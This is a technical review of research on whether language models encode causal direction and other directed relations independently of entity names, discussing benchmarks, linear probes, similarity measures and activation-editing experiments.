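Later models rarely confuse cause and effect when a text states the link. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,145 multiple-choice questions about causes described in short passages. It includes only pairs of events for which three strong models agreed that, without the passage, there was no reason to expect a causal link. Gemini 3 Pro answered 93.50% correctly and GPT-5 92.96%, compared with 95.8% for people. Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, reached 87.03%.

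Some of the wrong options reversed the cause and the effect. Gemini 3 Flash answered about 9% of the questions incorrectly, and 13.56% of those errors were reversals, so it reversed a causal link on little more than 1% of the questions. Irrelevant facts from the passage misled it more than three times as often. However, these scores combine passages that name the cause first with passages that name the effect first, so they don't show whether the remaining errors are concentrated in the second group.

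Models do much worse on longer texts, apparently because they miss causal links rather than because they get the direction wrong. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) asked models to rebuild the causal diagrams of 292 academic papers from the text alone. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with an overall score of 0.535 out of 1. The links it drew were mostly valid (precision 0.853), but it recovered only about 30% of the links in the original diagrams.

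### Replacing the names

Replacing real names with invented ones should not lower a model's score if the model follows only the relations in the text. *MemoReason* (2026) tested this for reasoning in general by replacing the entities in documents with fictitious ones. Where the replacement changed the correct answer, all nine models did worse. Where the answer stayed the same, the change in score ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three models got significantly worse. So new names alone had little effect, and most of the drop in scores came when the new document conflicted with what the model had memorized.

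*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) made a similar change to CLadder, replacing "smoking" with X1 and "cancer" with X2. On questions about interventions, the average accuracy of nine large open-weight models fell from 64.2% to 57.5%. For five smaller models, accuracy fell most on stories about familiar subjects, by 21.3 points for vaccines and 12.1 points for smoking. Their accuracy did not fall on CLadder's nonsense stories, but it was already close to chance.

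Some of the drop probably comes from the method. In one of Yu and Zhou's examples, the altered story still has people who "drink coffee" while the question uses "X2 coffee", so the model can't be sure the two mean the same thing. The models also had to answer at once, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, lost only 3.2 points. The losses on two other benchmarks were much bigger, but there Yu and Zhou replaced every noun, which also removes knowledge the questions require.

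Correct answers about invented names don't necessarily come from the causal structure either. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) reports that CLadder's creators found nonsense names made almost no difference to accuracy, and that recent reasoning models score above 90% on the benchmark. But when Clarke and colleagues deleted the description of the causal graph and the background conditions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they deleted all the probabilities, which makes the answers impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues think the models have learned patterns in how CLadder generates its questions, probably from copies of the benchmark in their training data.

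On CounterBench's own questions, Clarke and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 50%. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 79.1% using only superficial features of the question text. They describe the random forest's result as transfer from CLadder, so the two benchmarks seem to share surface patterns that a classifier can exploit without a language model. This bears directly on Ding and Zhang's transfer test, but they asked simpler questions, so the 79.1% doesn't carry over to their prompts. Training the same kind of classifier on those prompts would show how much of their 84 to 91% requires a language model.

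The poor score of GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to interpret. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that the much older Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 68.0% on CounterBench with no special instructions, and that GPT-4o scored 75.8% when told to work through the causal graph. A newer model should not do worse, so the difference may come from the prompts or from the benchmark's conventions. For example, the official answer to the question about Blaf and Ziklo is right only if nothing other than Blaf can cause Ziklo, which the story doesn't say.

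### What correct answers leave open

*Think Fast* (2026) describes a stricter test, which combines invented names with questions that a model cannot answer from surface patterns or by guessing yes or no. Each prompt sets out the rules of a fictional system, for instance that Dextranol becomes active when Rexvultane is toxic. The model has to name the variable to change, and its new state, to bring about a given outcome. Guessing succeeds in about 4.8% of cases, and the harder questions require tracing back through up to 15 steps. The example rule names the effect before the cause, so a model that took the first name for the cause would get it wrong.

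A model that does well on such questions must compute something that generalises across names, because it learned nothing about Dextranol in training. But very different computations would produce the same answers. One model might form a late-layer state at the last token that marks, in the same way for every pair of names, whether the question agrees with the story. Another might mark each name as a cause or an effect in an early layer, leave those marks at the names' tokens, and look them up after processing the question. A probe on the second model's last token might find no general representation of causal direction at any layer, even though the model answers every question correctly.

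A reasoning model might not need either mechanism. It could write "Rexvultane affects Dextranol" in its reasoning and refer back to that sentence when it answers. The causal direction would then be in the generated text rather than in a hidden state at the end of the prompt.

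## Probes and similarity tests for other directed relations

Causation is one of many relations in which swapping the participants changes the meaning. Others include actions ("the lawyer saved the author"), spatial positions (a cup above a table) and category inclusion (every dog is an animal). If later layers represent relations in general, independently of the participants, studies of these other relations should show it. These studies have conflicting results, in large part because researchers measured different things.

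### Who did what to whom

In linguistics, the agent of an event is the participant who acts, and the patient is the one acted on. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for these roles in the hidden states of BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 and Persimmon, which have between 110 million and 8 billion parameters. They used versions trained only to predict words, to test whether word prediction alone teaches a model who did what to whom.

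Their first experiment used 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author", with four variants of each:

| | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Same roles | The attorney rescued the writer | The author was saved by the lawyer |
| Roles swapped | The author saved the lawyer | The attorney was rescued by the writer |

For each sentence they took the hidden state at the full stop (in BERT, at a marker that the model adds to every text) and compared it with the state for the original sentence. Their measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

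cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

The important comparison is between two variants of "The lawyer saved the author". "The author saved the lawyer" keeps the grammar but reverses the event, while "The author was saved by the lawyer" describes the same event in the passive. Both variants reverse the order of the nouns, so noun order can't make either one more similar to the original.

In all four models, the sentence with the opposite meaning was closer to the original than the passive sentence was. The effect was weakest in Llama 2, where Denning and colleagues estimated that it would hold for 77 to 91% of such sentence sets. These figures are for the last layer, but the pattern was the same at the other layers. In contrast, the 117 people who rated the sentences' similarity put the passive sentence much closer to the original. They rated the sentence with the opposite meaning, "The author saved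 the lawyer", as no closer to the original than "The attorney was rescued by the writer", which shares neither the original's meaning nor its grammar.

Grammar therefore affects the overall state more than roles do, but the roles could still be there. Cosine similarity uses every number in the hidden state, so a property that changes only a few of them barely affects it. In an invented example, each state has one number for grammar, one for topic and one for who saved whom:

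| Sentence | Hidden state | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer saved the author (original) | (3, 5, 1) | 1 |
| The author saved the lawyer | (3, 5, −1) | 0.94 |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | (−3, 5, 1) | 0.49 |

The sentence with the wrong meaning is far more similar to the original, but a probe that used only the third number would classify all three sentences correctly.

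Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, measured the cosine similarity of synonym pairs and antonym pairs in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In the middle of the network, the two kinds of pair had almost the same similarity, but a linear probe recognised 98% of antonym pairs at its best layer.

### Sentence structures the classifier had not seen

Denning and colleagues anticipated this problem and trained classifiers in a second experiment. A classifier trained only on active and passive sentences could rely on noun order and the word "by", so they wrote 1,200 sentences in 12 structures, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man". They used 50 sets of nouns and wrote every structure in two versions, with the giver and the recipient swapped. The classifier received the difference between two sentences' hidden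 states and had to decide whether the same person was the giver in both. They trained it on ten structures and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 possible held-out pairs.

Accuracy was mostly below 60%, with 50% expected from guessing. Layer 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers did best, averaging between 59 and 67%. Its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which two structures were held out, and more than a third of the 66 tests were at or below chance. The only other layer to exceed 60% was layer 1 of Llama 2, so roles did not become easier to read with depth. As a rough human benchmark, 70.3% of participants rated a pair with the same roles as more similar than a pair with swapped roles.

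Denning and colleagues got better results when they repeated the test on attention weights. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head has its own weights, which determine how much every token draws on every other token. They tested only BERT's 144 heads because the method requires tokens to attend to later ones, which the other models' tokens can't do. The best head, in one of BERT's last layers, scored 79% and did about equally well however much the two structures differed. In most structures, the verb attended more to the agent than to the patient in this head, wherever the two appeared in the sentence. Picking the best of 144 heads inflates its score, but many others also scored well above chance. Denning and colleagues did not test whether BERT uses these heads when it predicts words.

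### How far the negative result reaches

The hidden-state result is evidence against a general record of roles at the end of a sentence, but there are several reasons not to extend it to the hypothesis about causes.

One limitation is that the experiments did not ask the model any questions. A model has little need to summarise who did what at the full stop, because later tokens can still attend to the nouns and the verb. Denning and colleagues deliberately avoided questions because a model might represent the roles but fail by misunderstanding a word like "agent". But a model that works out roles only when a question requires them would fail their test and still answer correctly. Averaging the states of all tokens made no real difference to the first experiment's results, but that experiment used only the similarity measure.

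A bigger problem is that their classifier needed information about particular nouns. "The man gave the woman the milk" and "The woman gave the man the milk" each have one giver and one recipient, so a classifier can tell them apart only if the state binds "man" or "woman" to a role. Ding and Zhang's probe needed only a signal for whether the question matched the story. A model could easily have that signal at its last token without any record there of which name fills which role.

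Denning and colleagues tested on new sentence structures but used the same 50 sets of nouns in training and testing, whereas Ding and Zhang changed both the entities and the wording when they moved to CounterBench. Denning and colleagues' low scores therefore don't measure how well a classifier handles new entities, but they show that it can do badly on new sentence structures even when it was trained on the same nouns.

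The models are also old and small, and none was trained as an assistant. Size made no obvious difference among the four, but the largest has only 8 billion parameters. A newer paper, *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), looks at individual neurons and reports that those that respond selectively to agents matter for role understanding in small models but interfere with it in large ones. A probe could correctly label one of its example sentences, "The dog took a long walk in the park", without following the grammar, because a walk can't take a dog. To remove such clues, Denning and colleagues chose nouns that could fill either role. They suspect that these clues helped the earlier probes that did find roles in hidden states.

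### Broader and narrower words

The relation between "dog" and "animal" gives a cleaner test of direction, since swapping the words changes the relation from broader term to narrower term. Diera and Scherp used 1,000 word pairs for each of five categories: synonyms, antonyms, broader terms, narrower terms and unrelated words. They put each pair into neutral sentences such as "The word A relates to B" and trained probes on Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. No word appeared in both the training and test pairs.

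They then reversed the words in each test pair, which should turn "broader" into "narrower" and the other way round. The table shows the share of pairs that the probe labelled correctly before and after the reversal:

| Model | Broader-term pairs | Same pairs reversed | Narrower-term pairs | Same pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 69% | 60% | 67% | 43% |
| GPT-2 | 71% | 63% | 74% | 45% |
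| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 81% | 89% | 65% |

Diera and Scherp stress the drops and conclude that the models favour one direction of the hierarchy over the other. The scores after reversal also show that Llama 3.1's states carry direction for words that the probe had never seen. A probe that ignored word order would give a pair the same label before and after reversal, so it would mislabel every reversed pair that it had originally got right. At a layer where it had scored 88%, it would then score at most 12%. The actual probe scored 81% and 65% after reversal.

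Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, got a much more negative result from the same model. They too kept the training and test words apart. Their probe scored a pair of words for each relation r as

score = wᵀ M v

where w and v are the two words' hidden states and M is a matrix learned for that relation. Unlike cosine similarity, this score can change when w and v trade places. They counted a pair as a success only if the probe named the right relation in one order and the opposite relation in the other. For Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate was 25% for both broader and narrower terms, only 17 to 18 points above a control probe trained on random numbers. For parts and wholes, such as "leg" and "body", it was 7%. Their other two language models did worse.

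Diera and Scherp's figures imply a much higher rate on the same criterion. If the scores before and after reversal come from the same layer, the probe must have been right in both orders for at least 69% of the broader-term pairs and at least 54% of the narrower-term pairs.

The most likely reason for the gap is that Diera and Scherp put both words into one sentence, where attention could relate them. Cao and colleagues took the two words from separate sentences, so the probe had to predict the relation from two states computed independently. They also used the final layer for their main results. Their negative result is mostly about how a model arranges word meanings, whereas the causal hypothesis is about what a model does with two events in the same story.

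In another test relevant to entity independence, they replaced each word's hidden state in Llama with that of the preceding token, which removes the word but keeps its context. The direction score for broader and narrower terms fell by 17 points, about its whole advantage over the control. When they disrupted the context instead, the score fell by only one or two points. The little direction information their probe found in Llama therefore depended almost entirely on which words were involved. This is unsurprising, since the meanings of "animal" and "dog" determine which is broader. Causal direction can depend on context, because a story can make any event the cause of any other.

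### Above, below, left and right

Spatial relations are more like causal ones in this respect, because a text can place any object above any other. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, generated sentences such as "The cup is above the table" from 61 objects and six relations. They trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, to identify the relation from the hidden state just before the full stop. The probes were right every time at layers 8, 16 and 24 on objects absent from the training sentences.

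This is perfect transfer to new entities, and it was already present at a relative depth of 29%. But every sentence followed the same template and contained the relation word, so a probe only had to detect the word "above". The label stays the same when the cup and the table trade places. To test direction, the labels would need to be the same for "The cup is above the table" and "The table is below the cup", and different for "The table is above the cup". The transfer resembles Ding and Zhang's finding that a probe at layer 8 transferred easily between kinds of CLadder story as long as the wording stayed the same.

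Tehenan and colleagues also report that the representation of space becomes more orderly with depth. They compared the probe vectors for opposite relations, on a scale where 1 means that the vectors point in exactly opposite directions:

| Layer | Above and below, full hidden state | Above and below, reduced to three axes | Left and right, full hidden state | In front and behind, full hidden state |
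|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| 24 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.11 |

The improvement for "above" and "below" appears only after principal component analysis, which finds the few axes along which a set of vectors varies most. Because the axes were fitted to the probe vectors themselves, the reduced space leaves out most of what opposite relations have in common. In the full space, "above" and "below" became slightly less opposed with depth, and "in front" and "behind" were never close to opposites. The evidence that later layers encode spatial relations more cleanly is therefore weak.

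### Which layers, and at which token

Diera and Scherp conclude that semantic relations are strongest in the middle layers, but one of their two measures could hardly have shown anything else. It is the average layer number, weighted by the probe's accuracy a at each layer l:

centre = Σ l·a / Σ a

They divide the result by the highest layer number to put it on a scale from 0 to 1. If accuracy were the same at every layer, the centre would be 0.5. In a 32-layer model where accuracy climbed steadily from 60% at the first layer to 80% at the last, the centre would be only 0.53. The other measure, the layer with the highest accuracy, would be more useful, but its confidence intervals are wide and it varies across relations and models.

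Diera and Scherp also tested the Llama probes on the unfamiliar sentence "A occurs with B". Accuracy averaged over all layers fell from 72% to 47%, but the best single layer scored 92%. With the bare word pair and no sentence, the average was 55% and the best layer scored 74%. Some layers therefore handled new wording far better than others, much as in Ding and Zhang's transfer test. Diera and Scherp suspect that the other layers still contained the information but the probes' calibration failed there. They do not say which layers did well, which we would need to know to test the hypothesis about depth.

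Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, tested a probe at different layers on four properties of a text: its language, its tense, whether it states an opinion and whether it is true. The probe reads the model's internal state for the text alone and predicts how the model would answer a question about it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe did well on language and tense from the early layers, while its results for truth and opinion peaked in the middle layers. In Gemma-2-2B, the probe's predicted probabilities matched the model's own less closely in the last layers for every property.

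Valer and colleagues also varied the questions, for example asking for "Valid" or "Invalid" instead of "True" or "False". The choice of words made little difference in Llama at any depth. In Gemma it mattered a good deal in early layers and less in later ones, which modestly supports the idea that representations become independent of wording with depth. However, their "relations" link a text to one of its properties, not two participants that could be swapped, so the study can't show whether a model distinguishes a relation from its reverse.

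The peak in the middle has a precedent in older work on factual relations. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether one linear formula could stand in for everything a model does between reading "Miles Davis plays the" and producing "trumpet". For each relation they looked for a matrix W and a vector b such that

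o ≈ W s + b

Here s is the hidden state at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and o is the final-layer state from which the model, GPT-J, predicts the answer. They calculated W by measuring how small changes in s change o, averaged over eight examples, and then applied the formula to new subjects. For 48% of their 47 relations, the formula reproduced the model's prediction for more than 60% of subjects. It almost never did so for the relation between a company and its chief executive, although GPT-J could name 69 chief executives correctly.

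A formula that works for new subjects is entity-independent in one sense, because the same W and b map any musician to an instrument. But the formula takes as input a state that contains many facts about the particular musician, and it retrieves those facts.

For the relation "plays the sport of", the formula worked on states from layers 7 to 17 of GPT-J's 28 layers and then failed abruptly. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that later layers at the subject's token drop information about the subject to make room for predicting the next word, here "plays". To test this, they removed the relation from the prompt, so that the sport's name came directly after the athlete's. The formula then kept improving in the later layers.

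The depth at which a relation is easiest to read therefore depends on what the model has to predict at that token. At a full stop or a subject's name, the next word usually has little to do with the relation, and late layers may well discard it. At the last token of Ding and Zhang's questions, late layers probably favour information relevant to answering "yes" or "no", and the representation of an upcoming "yes" would look much the same whether the story was about smoking or blickets. This could explain why their probe transferred well at layers 20 and 24 even if the model has no general representation of causal direction. It doesn't explain why transfer got worse at layer 28, where the answer should be easiest to read.

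## Editing hidden states to see whether the model uses the information

A probe may read information that the model doesn't use, either because later layers don't respond to changes along the relevant activation direction or because they recompute the information from earlier tokens. Editing the hidden state can test whether the model uses the information.

### Readable but unused

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, found a clear case of unused information. They gave language models sequences of symbols from hidden Markov models, which are random processes where an unseen condition changes from step to step and produces a visible symbol each time. Predicting the next symbol as well as possible requires a running estimate of how likely each condition is, called the belief. Probes could read this belief from the models' residual streams.

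To test whether the models used the information in their hidden states, the researchers took pairs of sequences with different beliefs and edited the state from one to resemble the state from the other. They either copied the entire state, copied only the part along the few axes where states vary most, or made the smallest change that would cause the probe to return the other belief. An edit succeeded if the model's prediction changed to the one the new belief implies.

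In Qwen-3-1.7B, all three edits generally worked, except in the first three layers for processes that change slowly and produce noisy symbols. There the probe decoded the belief well, but even copying the entire state failed, presumably because later layers could get the information from elsewhere. In OLMo-2-1B, the probe also decoded the belief well, but none of the edits worked in any form.

OLMo-2-1B is also bad at the task, which probably explains the failure. Copying the entire state at the last layer reproduces the model's prediction for the other sequence. If that prediction doesn't match what the belief implies, the model isn't basing its predictions on the belief. This resembles the gap that Ding and Zhang found between probe results and the answers models give.

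An edit can also fail because of how researchers fitted the probe. Emneby and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B on the names of two people and replaced the part of the first person's hidden state that lay along the probe's vector with the corresponding part of the second person's. The model should then have given the second person's decade of birth. With an unpenalised probe, its predictions were as far off as with no edit (a mean squared error of 13.7). With a penalised probe, the error fell to 7.1, close to the 6.4 they got from a vector trained to change the output. However, the unpenalised probe predicted birth years more accurately on the data used to fit it.

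### Removing one vector

Ding and Zhang made three kinds of edit to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all to the last token's state at layer 27 of 28. For the first, they needed a vector that separates forward questions from reversed ones. For each pair of prompts about a commonsense story, they calculated

d = h(forward) − h(reversed)

They then used singular value decomposition to find the single vector that accounts for as much of these differences as possible. They built a second vector the same way from nonsense stories.

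Next, they measured how differently the model continues the two prompts in a pair. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two sets of next-word probabilities, p and q:

KL = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

The sum runs over all possible next words x, and the result is 0 if the two sets are identical. Over 30 commonsense pairs the average was 0.172. They projected out various things from the states and measured it again:

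| What they removed | Change in KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Vector from commonsense pairs | −96.3% |
| Vector from nonsense pairs | −31.7% |
| Everything a linear probe could use to predict the label | −21.6% |
| Random vector | +0.7% |

Ding and Zhang conclude that the model uses the commonsense vector when it compares the two questions. Removing a random vector has no effect, which supports this conclusion, but there are several reasons to doubt it, none of which they discuss.

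The main one is that they built the vector from the same differences they then measured. With a single pair, the result would be guaranteed. In the earlier toy example, the forward question had the state (1.5, 0.5) and the reversed one (0.2, 1.4), so the difference is (1.3, −0.9). Projecting out this vector turns both states into (0.72, 1.04), so the outputs must be identical, whether the difference came from causal direction or just from one question ending with "cancer" and the other with "smoking".

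With many pairs, one vector can remove only what their differences have in common, so the 96.3% means that nearly everything in the differences that affects the output lies along one line. But a vector chosen to capture those differences was bound to do far better than a random one. A fairer comparison would use a vector built from pairs of questions about something else, such as "Does Trune dislike Vork?" and "Does Vork dislike Trune?" It also matters whether the 30 test pairs were among those used to build the vector.

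The line may just run from "no" to "yes". At layer 27, the model has nearly finished computing its next word, so the difference between two prompts there is probably how strongly each favours one answer. Both prompts could even produce the same answer. For example, a KL divergence of about 0.17 could come from a 95% probability of "yes" for one and 73% for the other.

The result for label erasure fits this reading. LEACE changes the states just enough that no linear probe can tell the labels apart. If the label is forward or reversed, and the model's output depended on it, erasing it should have removed most of the difference between the paired outputs, but almost 80% remained. One explanation is that the model leans toward "yes" for the forward question in some pairs and for the reversed question in others. The singular value decomposition ignores the sign of a difference, so its vector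 covers both cases, whereas label erasure removes only what consistently separates forward questions from reversed ones. The model answered only 54% of the commonsense questions correctly, so its "yes" and "no" were only loosely related to the correct answer.

### The nonsense vector as a control

The result for the nonsense vector matters most for entity independence. If the model represented causal direction in the same way for all entities, the vectors separating forward from reversed questions would be nearly the same for blickets and for cancer, and removing either one would have about the same effect. Removing the nonsense vector had about a third of the effect of removing the vector for real entities. That is still much more than the effect of removing the random vector, so the nonsense and real-entity vectors probably overlap in part.

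Ding and Zhang call the nonsense vector a "sham" and expect it to be uninformative. Under their definition, a hidden state encodes the right answer only if the sham performs at chance, and they take chance performance as evidence that the readout is specific to commonsense stories. A fully entity-independent representation would fail this condition, because nonsense stories would also produce an informative vector. In the main text, they therefore treat failure to transfer to nonsense words as a sign that the controls worked, but in the appendix they treat successful transfer as a sign of abstraction.

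The model could represent causal direction independently of entities at layer 24 and in some other form by layer 27, since the probe transferred best at layer 24 and less well at layer 28. Repeating the removal at layer 24 would test this. It would also help to know how much removing the commonsense vector reduces the difference between *nonsense* prompts. Ding and Zhang measured KL divergences for nonsense pairs but report percentages only for commonsense pairs.

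### Moving the state along the vector

If the commonsense vector controlled the answer, moving a hidden state along it should change the model's answer. The average position along the vector was 26.3 for commonsense prompts and 24.1 for anti-commonsense ones, with a standard deviation of about 4 in each group. Ding and Zhang moved the states for all 80 anti-commonsense prompts to 26.3, and accuracy rose from 50.0% to 51.2%, a gain of one answer. When they moved the states to 33.8, well beyond the commonsense average, accuracy was 48.7%. Moving them along the nonsense vector or a random vector had just as little effect.

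They describe this as a lack of detectable effect, since 80 prompts cannot reliably reveal changes smaller than about ten percentage points. They also don't report the most natural experiment. Because the vector is supposed to separate forward from reversed questions, that experiment would give a forward question the position of its reversed partner. Their methods section describes this, but the reported results use group averages instead, and moving an anti-commonsense story to the commonsense average doesn't reverse its causal direction. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the model ignores causal direction, and it is no evidence that the model uses it.

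### Copying the entire state

The third edit did change answers. For each of the 42 anti-commonsense questions that the model got wrong, Ding and Zhang chose a commonsense question that it got right, nearly always one with the same type of causal graph. They then copied the entire last-token state from the commonsense question into the anti-commonsense one.

| State given to the model | Wrong answers corrected |
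|---|---|
| Its own (no real change) | 0 of 42 |
| Its own plus the average change across all pairs | 8 of 42 (19.0%) |
| From a randomly chosen question | 13 of 42 (31.0%) |
| From the matched commonsense question | 24 of 42 (57.1%) |

They conclude that the state at layer 27 carries enough information to correct more than half of the answers. But a state copied this late may already contain the other question's finished answer. They describe layer 27 as the last block of the transformer, which suggests that they number the layers from zero. In that case the model only has to convert the state into word probabilities, so it must give the same answer it gave to the commonsense question. The 57.1% would then mean only that the two questions had the same correct answer in 24 of the 42 pairs. If they number the layers from one, one layer remains that could still draw on the original story, but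 the copied state is likely to dominate.

Since there are only two possible answers, copying an unrelated "yes" or "no" would correct about half of the mistakes. The 57.1% result is compatible with that, as its 95% interval runs from 43% to 71%. Ding and Zhang compare it with the 31.0% for random questions, which they attribute to a mild tendency toward "yes". A better control would be to copy the state from a commonsense question whose correct answer is the opposite of the one needed. This should still help if the copied state carried something about the anti-commonsense story's causal direction, but would correct nothing if it carried only an answer.

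The average change did worse than a random state, and they infer that the useful information is specific to each question. But averaging would also cancel out the information if some of the copied states encoded "yes" and others "no". A more informative experiment would copy a state from a nonsense story into a real one at layers 20 to 24, where their probe transferred and the model still has several layers left.

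### Where information moves when a model reads about causes

Edits at one late layer can't show where a model works out causal direction. Two studies have looked at how information moves between tokens in causal texts.

In *Causal Interventions on Causal Paths*, Lee, Lum and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019. They used sentences that join a cause and an effect with "because" or "so", such as one in which Alice goes to a craft fair because she wants to buy handmade gifts. They measured what share of each attention head's weight ran between the words for the cause and the words for the effect. The heads with the largest shares were mostly in the first two or three layers, much earlier than the hypothesis would suggest. But attention between the two halves of a sentence doesn't show that the model treats one of them as the cause.

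They also replaced words to make sentences nonsensical, for example by saying that John has to do something because he is going to a place where nobody would do it. They patched each head's output between the sensible and nonsensical versions, using five templates with roughly 4,800 to 7,500 sentences each. A few heads in the middle and late layers had the largest effects. Three of them, in layers 9, 11 and 12, stood out in most templates.

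Some late heads in GPT-2 therefore depend on the entities, since they respond to whether particular words make sense together. But predicting a plausible word requires such knowledge, and the model could represent causal direction more abstractly elsewhere. The study didn't test that, because none of its sentences used invented words or swapped the cause and the effect.

In their work on *METER*, Li and colleagues also traced information through the small model Qwen3-4B as it answered multiple-choice questions. For 500 questions, annotators marked the evidence in the passage. The researchers then calculated a saliency score for each pair of tokens at each layer. The score estimates how much the flow of information from one token to the other matters for the output.

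For questions about stated causes, information flowed strongly from both the evidence and the question to the chosen option in the early layers, and mainly from that option to the final token in the deep layers. The evidence mattered much less for questions about interventions or hypothetical changes, and Qwen3-4B answered only 53% and 43% of these correctly, respectively, far fewer than for stated causes. When it answered a stated-cause question incorrectly, evidence scored lower than when it answered correctly (0.125 against 0.169), and irrelevant text scored higher (0.126 against 0.095). Giving the model the evidence separately in the prompt raised its accuracy by 2.5 to 4.6 points, depending on the type of question.

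These scores show which tokens mattered but not what information they carried. They suggest that the model does much of the matching between story and question early, at the tokens of the answer options, and that later layers mostly pass on the result. A late state at the last token would then contain an answer, while the causal relation would remain at earlier tokens. Ding and Zhang's yes-or-no prompts have no list of options, so the model may process them differently.

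### Copying what a model has learned about a graph

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) copied entire hidden states at several depths, which shows how the effect grows through the network. They gave Llama-3.1-8B long lists of words produced by random walks on two graphs of 16 nouns, one a four-by-four grid and the other a ring. The model had to continue the walk with a word linked to the last one. It could learn the links only from the prompt, because they were unrelated to the nouns' meanings.

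The researchers made 200 pairs of prompts, one from each graph, ending on the same word. They copied the last token's state from one prompt into the run on the other and measured how far the model's preferences moved toward the first graph, from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete transfer). They also scored links that the receiving prompt had never shown, where a positive score means that the model favours them:

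| Layer (of 32) | Transfer of preferences | Score for links missing from the receiving prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.598 | −2.8 |
| 26 | 0.860 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 0.987 | 2.0 |

The late states therefore carry information about links that the receiving prompt did not contain. The copied state came from a run on a 1,400-token walk through a graph with at most 24 links. These links had almost certainly appeared in that walk, so the result doesn't show that the model inferred links that were absent from both inputs. Almost complete transfer at layer 30 is also unsurprising, because by then the state largely consists of a preference for certain next words.

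A second experiment separates shared information from information specific to each prompt. Kowalyshyn and colleagues averaged the states for 1,000 prompts from each graph and subtracted one average from the other. They added the resulting vector to the states of new ring prompts at layers 20 to 28. At its original length, the vector moved the model's preferences 8.7% of the way toward the grid. At five times that length, it moved them 44.9% of the way, compared with 1.9% for a random vector of the same length. It was much less effective at producing preferences for specific links.

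So the model has a general signal for the type of graph, but most of what determines the next word is specific to the prompt. A model could represent causes in the same way, with a general signal for causal direction and separate information about which event is which. But this experiment can't show whether a model represents direction, because a walk can cross the graph's links either way.

### One vector with opposite effects

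Shu (2026), in *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*, tested more directly whether a vector that works for new names also has the same effect on a model's choices. Shu used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. In the prompts, two people each have a colour (Lina is red, Niko is blue), and the question is about one of them. The relation Shu looked for is whether the two colours are the same or different.

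About halfway through each network, near the end of the question, the output of the attention part contained a strong signal for this relation that was mostly the same whichever person the question was about. Shu fitted one vector for it using 128 groups of names and tested it on 64 groups with other names, where it accounted for 80 to 89% of the signal's strength. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the relation made up 22% of the measured variation at a shallow layer, 82% halfway through and 69% at a deep layer. At the next token, where the model predicts the answer, it made up only 15% in the deep layer. These results support the idea that models represent a relation independently of the entities involved, but at middle depth and mostly before the last token.

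The vector also had some effect on the output. Shu replaced the signal with a vector estimated from other names. In all three models, this brought the preference for the correct person's colour closer to its original value than a random vector or the same vector with its sign reversed did.

But when Shu added the same vector, in the same amount, to two types of prompt in Qwen2.5-1.5B, it had opposite effects. It increased the preference for the right colour by 0.00304 in prompts where the possible answers were orange and purple, but decreased it by 0.00223 in prompts that used different words, with red and blue as the answers. In Llama-3.2-1B, both effects were positive.

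This can happen because the effect of a small edit depends on how the later layers respond:

change in output ≈ g · v

Here v is the added vector and g measures how sensitive the output is to each number in the state. The model's later layers determine g, which varies with the prompt. Adding v = (1, 0) raises the output by 2 in a prompt where g = (2, 1) but lowers it by 1 in a prompt where g = (−1, 1), even though a probe could read the relation equally well in both.

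The effects are tiny. They are differences in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities, and a change of 0.003 shifts a probability of 50% by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The relation is also symmetric ("Lina's colour matches Niko's" means the same with the names swapped), which makes it easier to represent than cause and effect. Still, the result suggests that when an edit doesn't change the answers, as with Ding and Zhang's, the representation may still exist and affect other prompts. It also suggests that a vector that steers answers in one template may not do so in another, even if a probe based on it transfers perfectly.

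### What edits along a vector can and can't establish

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explained how an edit along a vector can change the output in the expected way even if the model never uses that vector. Suppose a state has two numbers. The first differs between two prompts, but no later layer uses it. The second is the same in both prompts, but later layers would react if it changed. Let the states be (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Replacing the second state's component along the vector (1, 1) with the first state's component turns the second state into (0, 1). The output changes because the second number is now 1, although it was 0 in both prompts.

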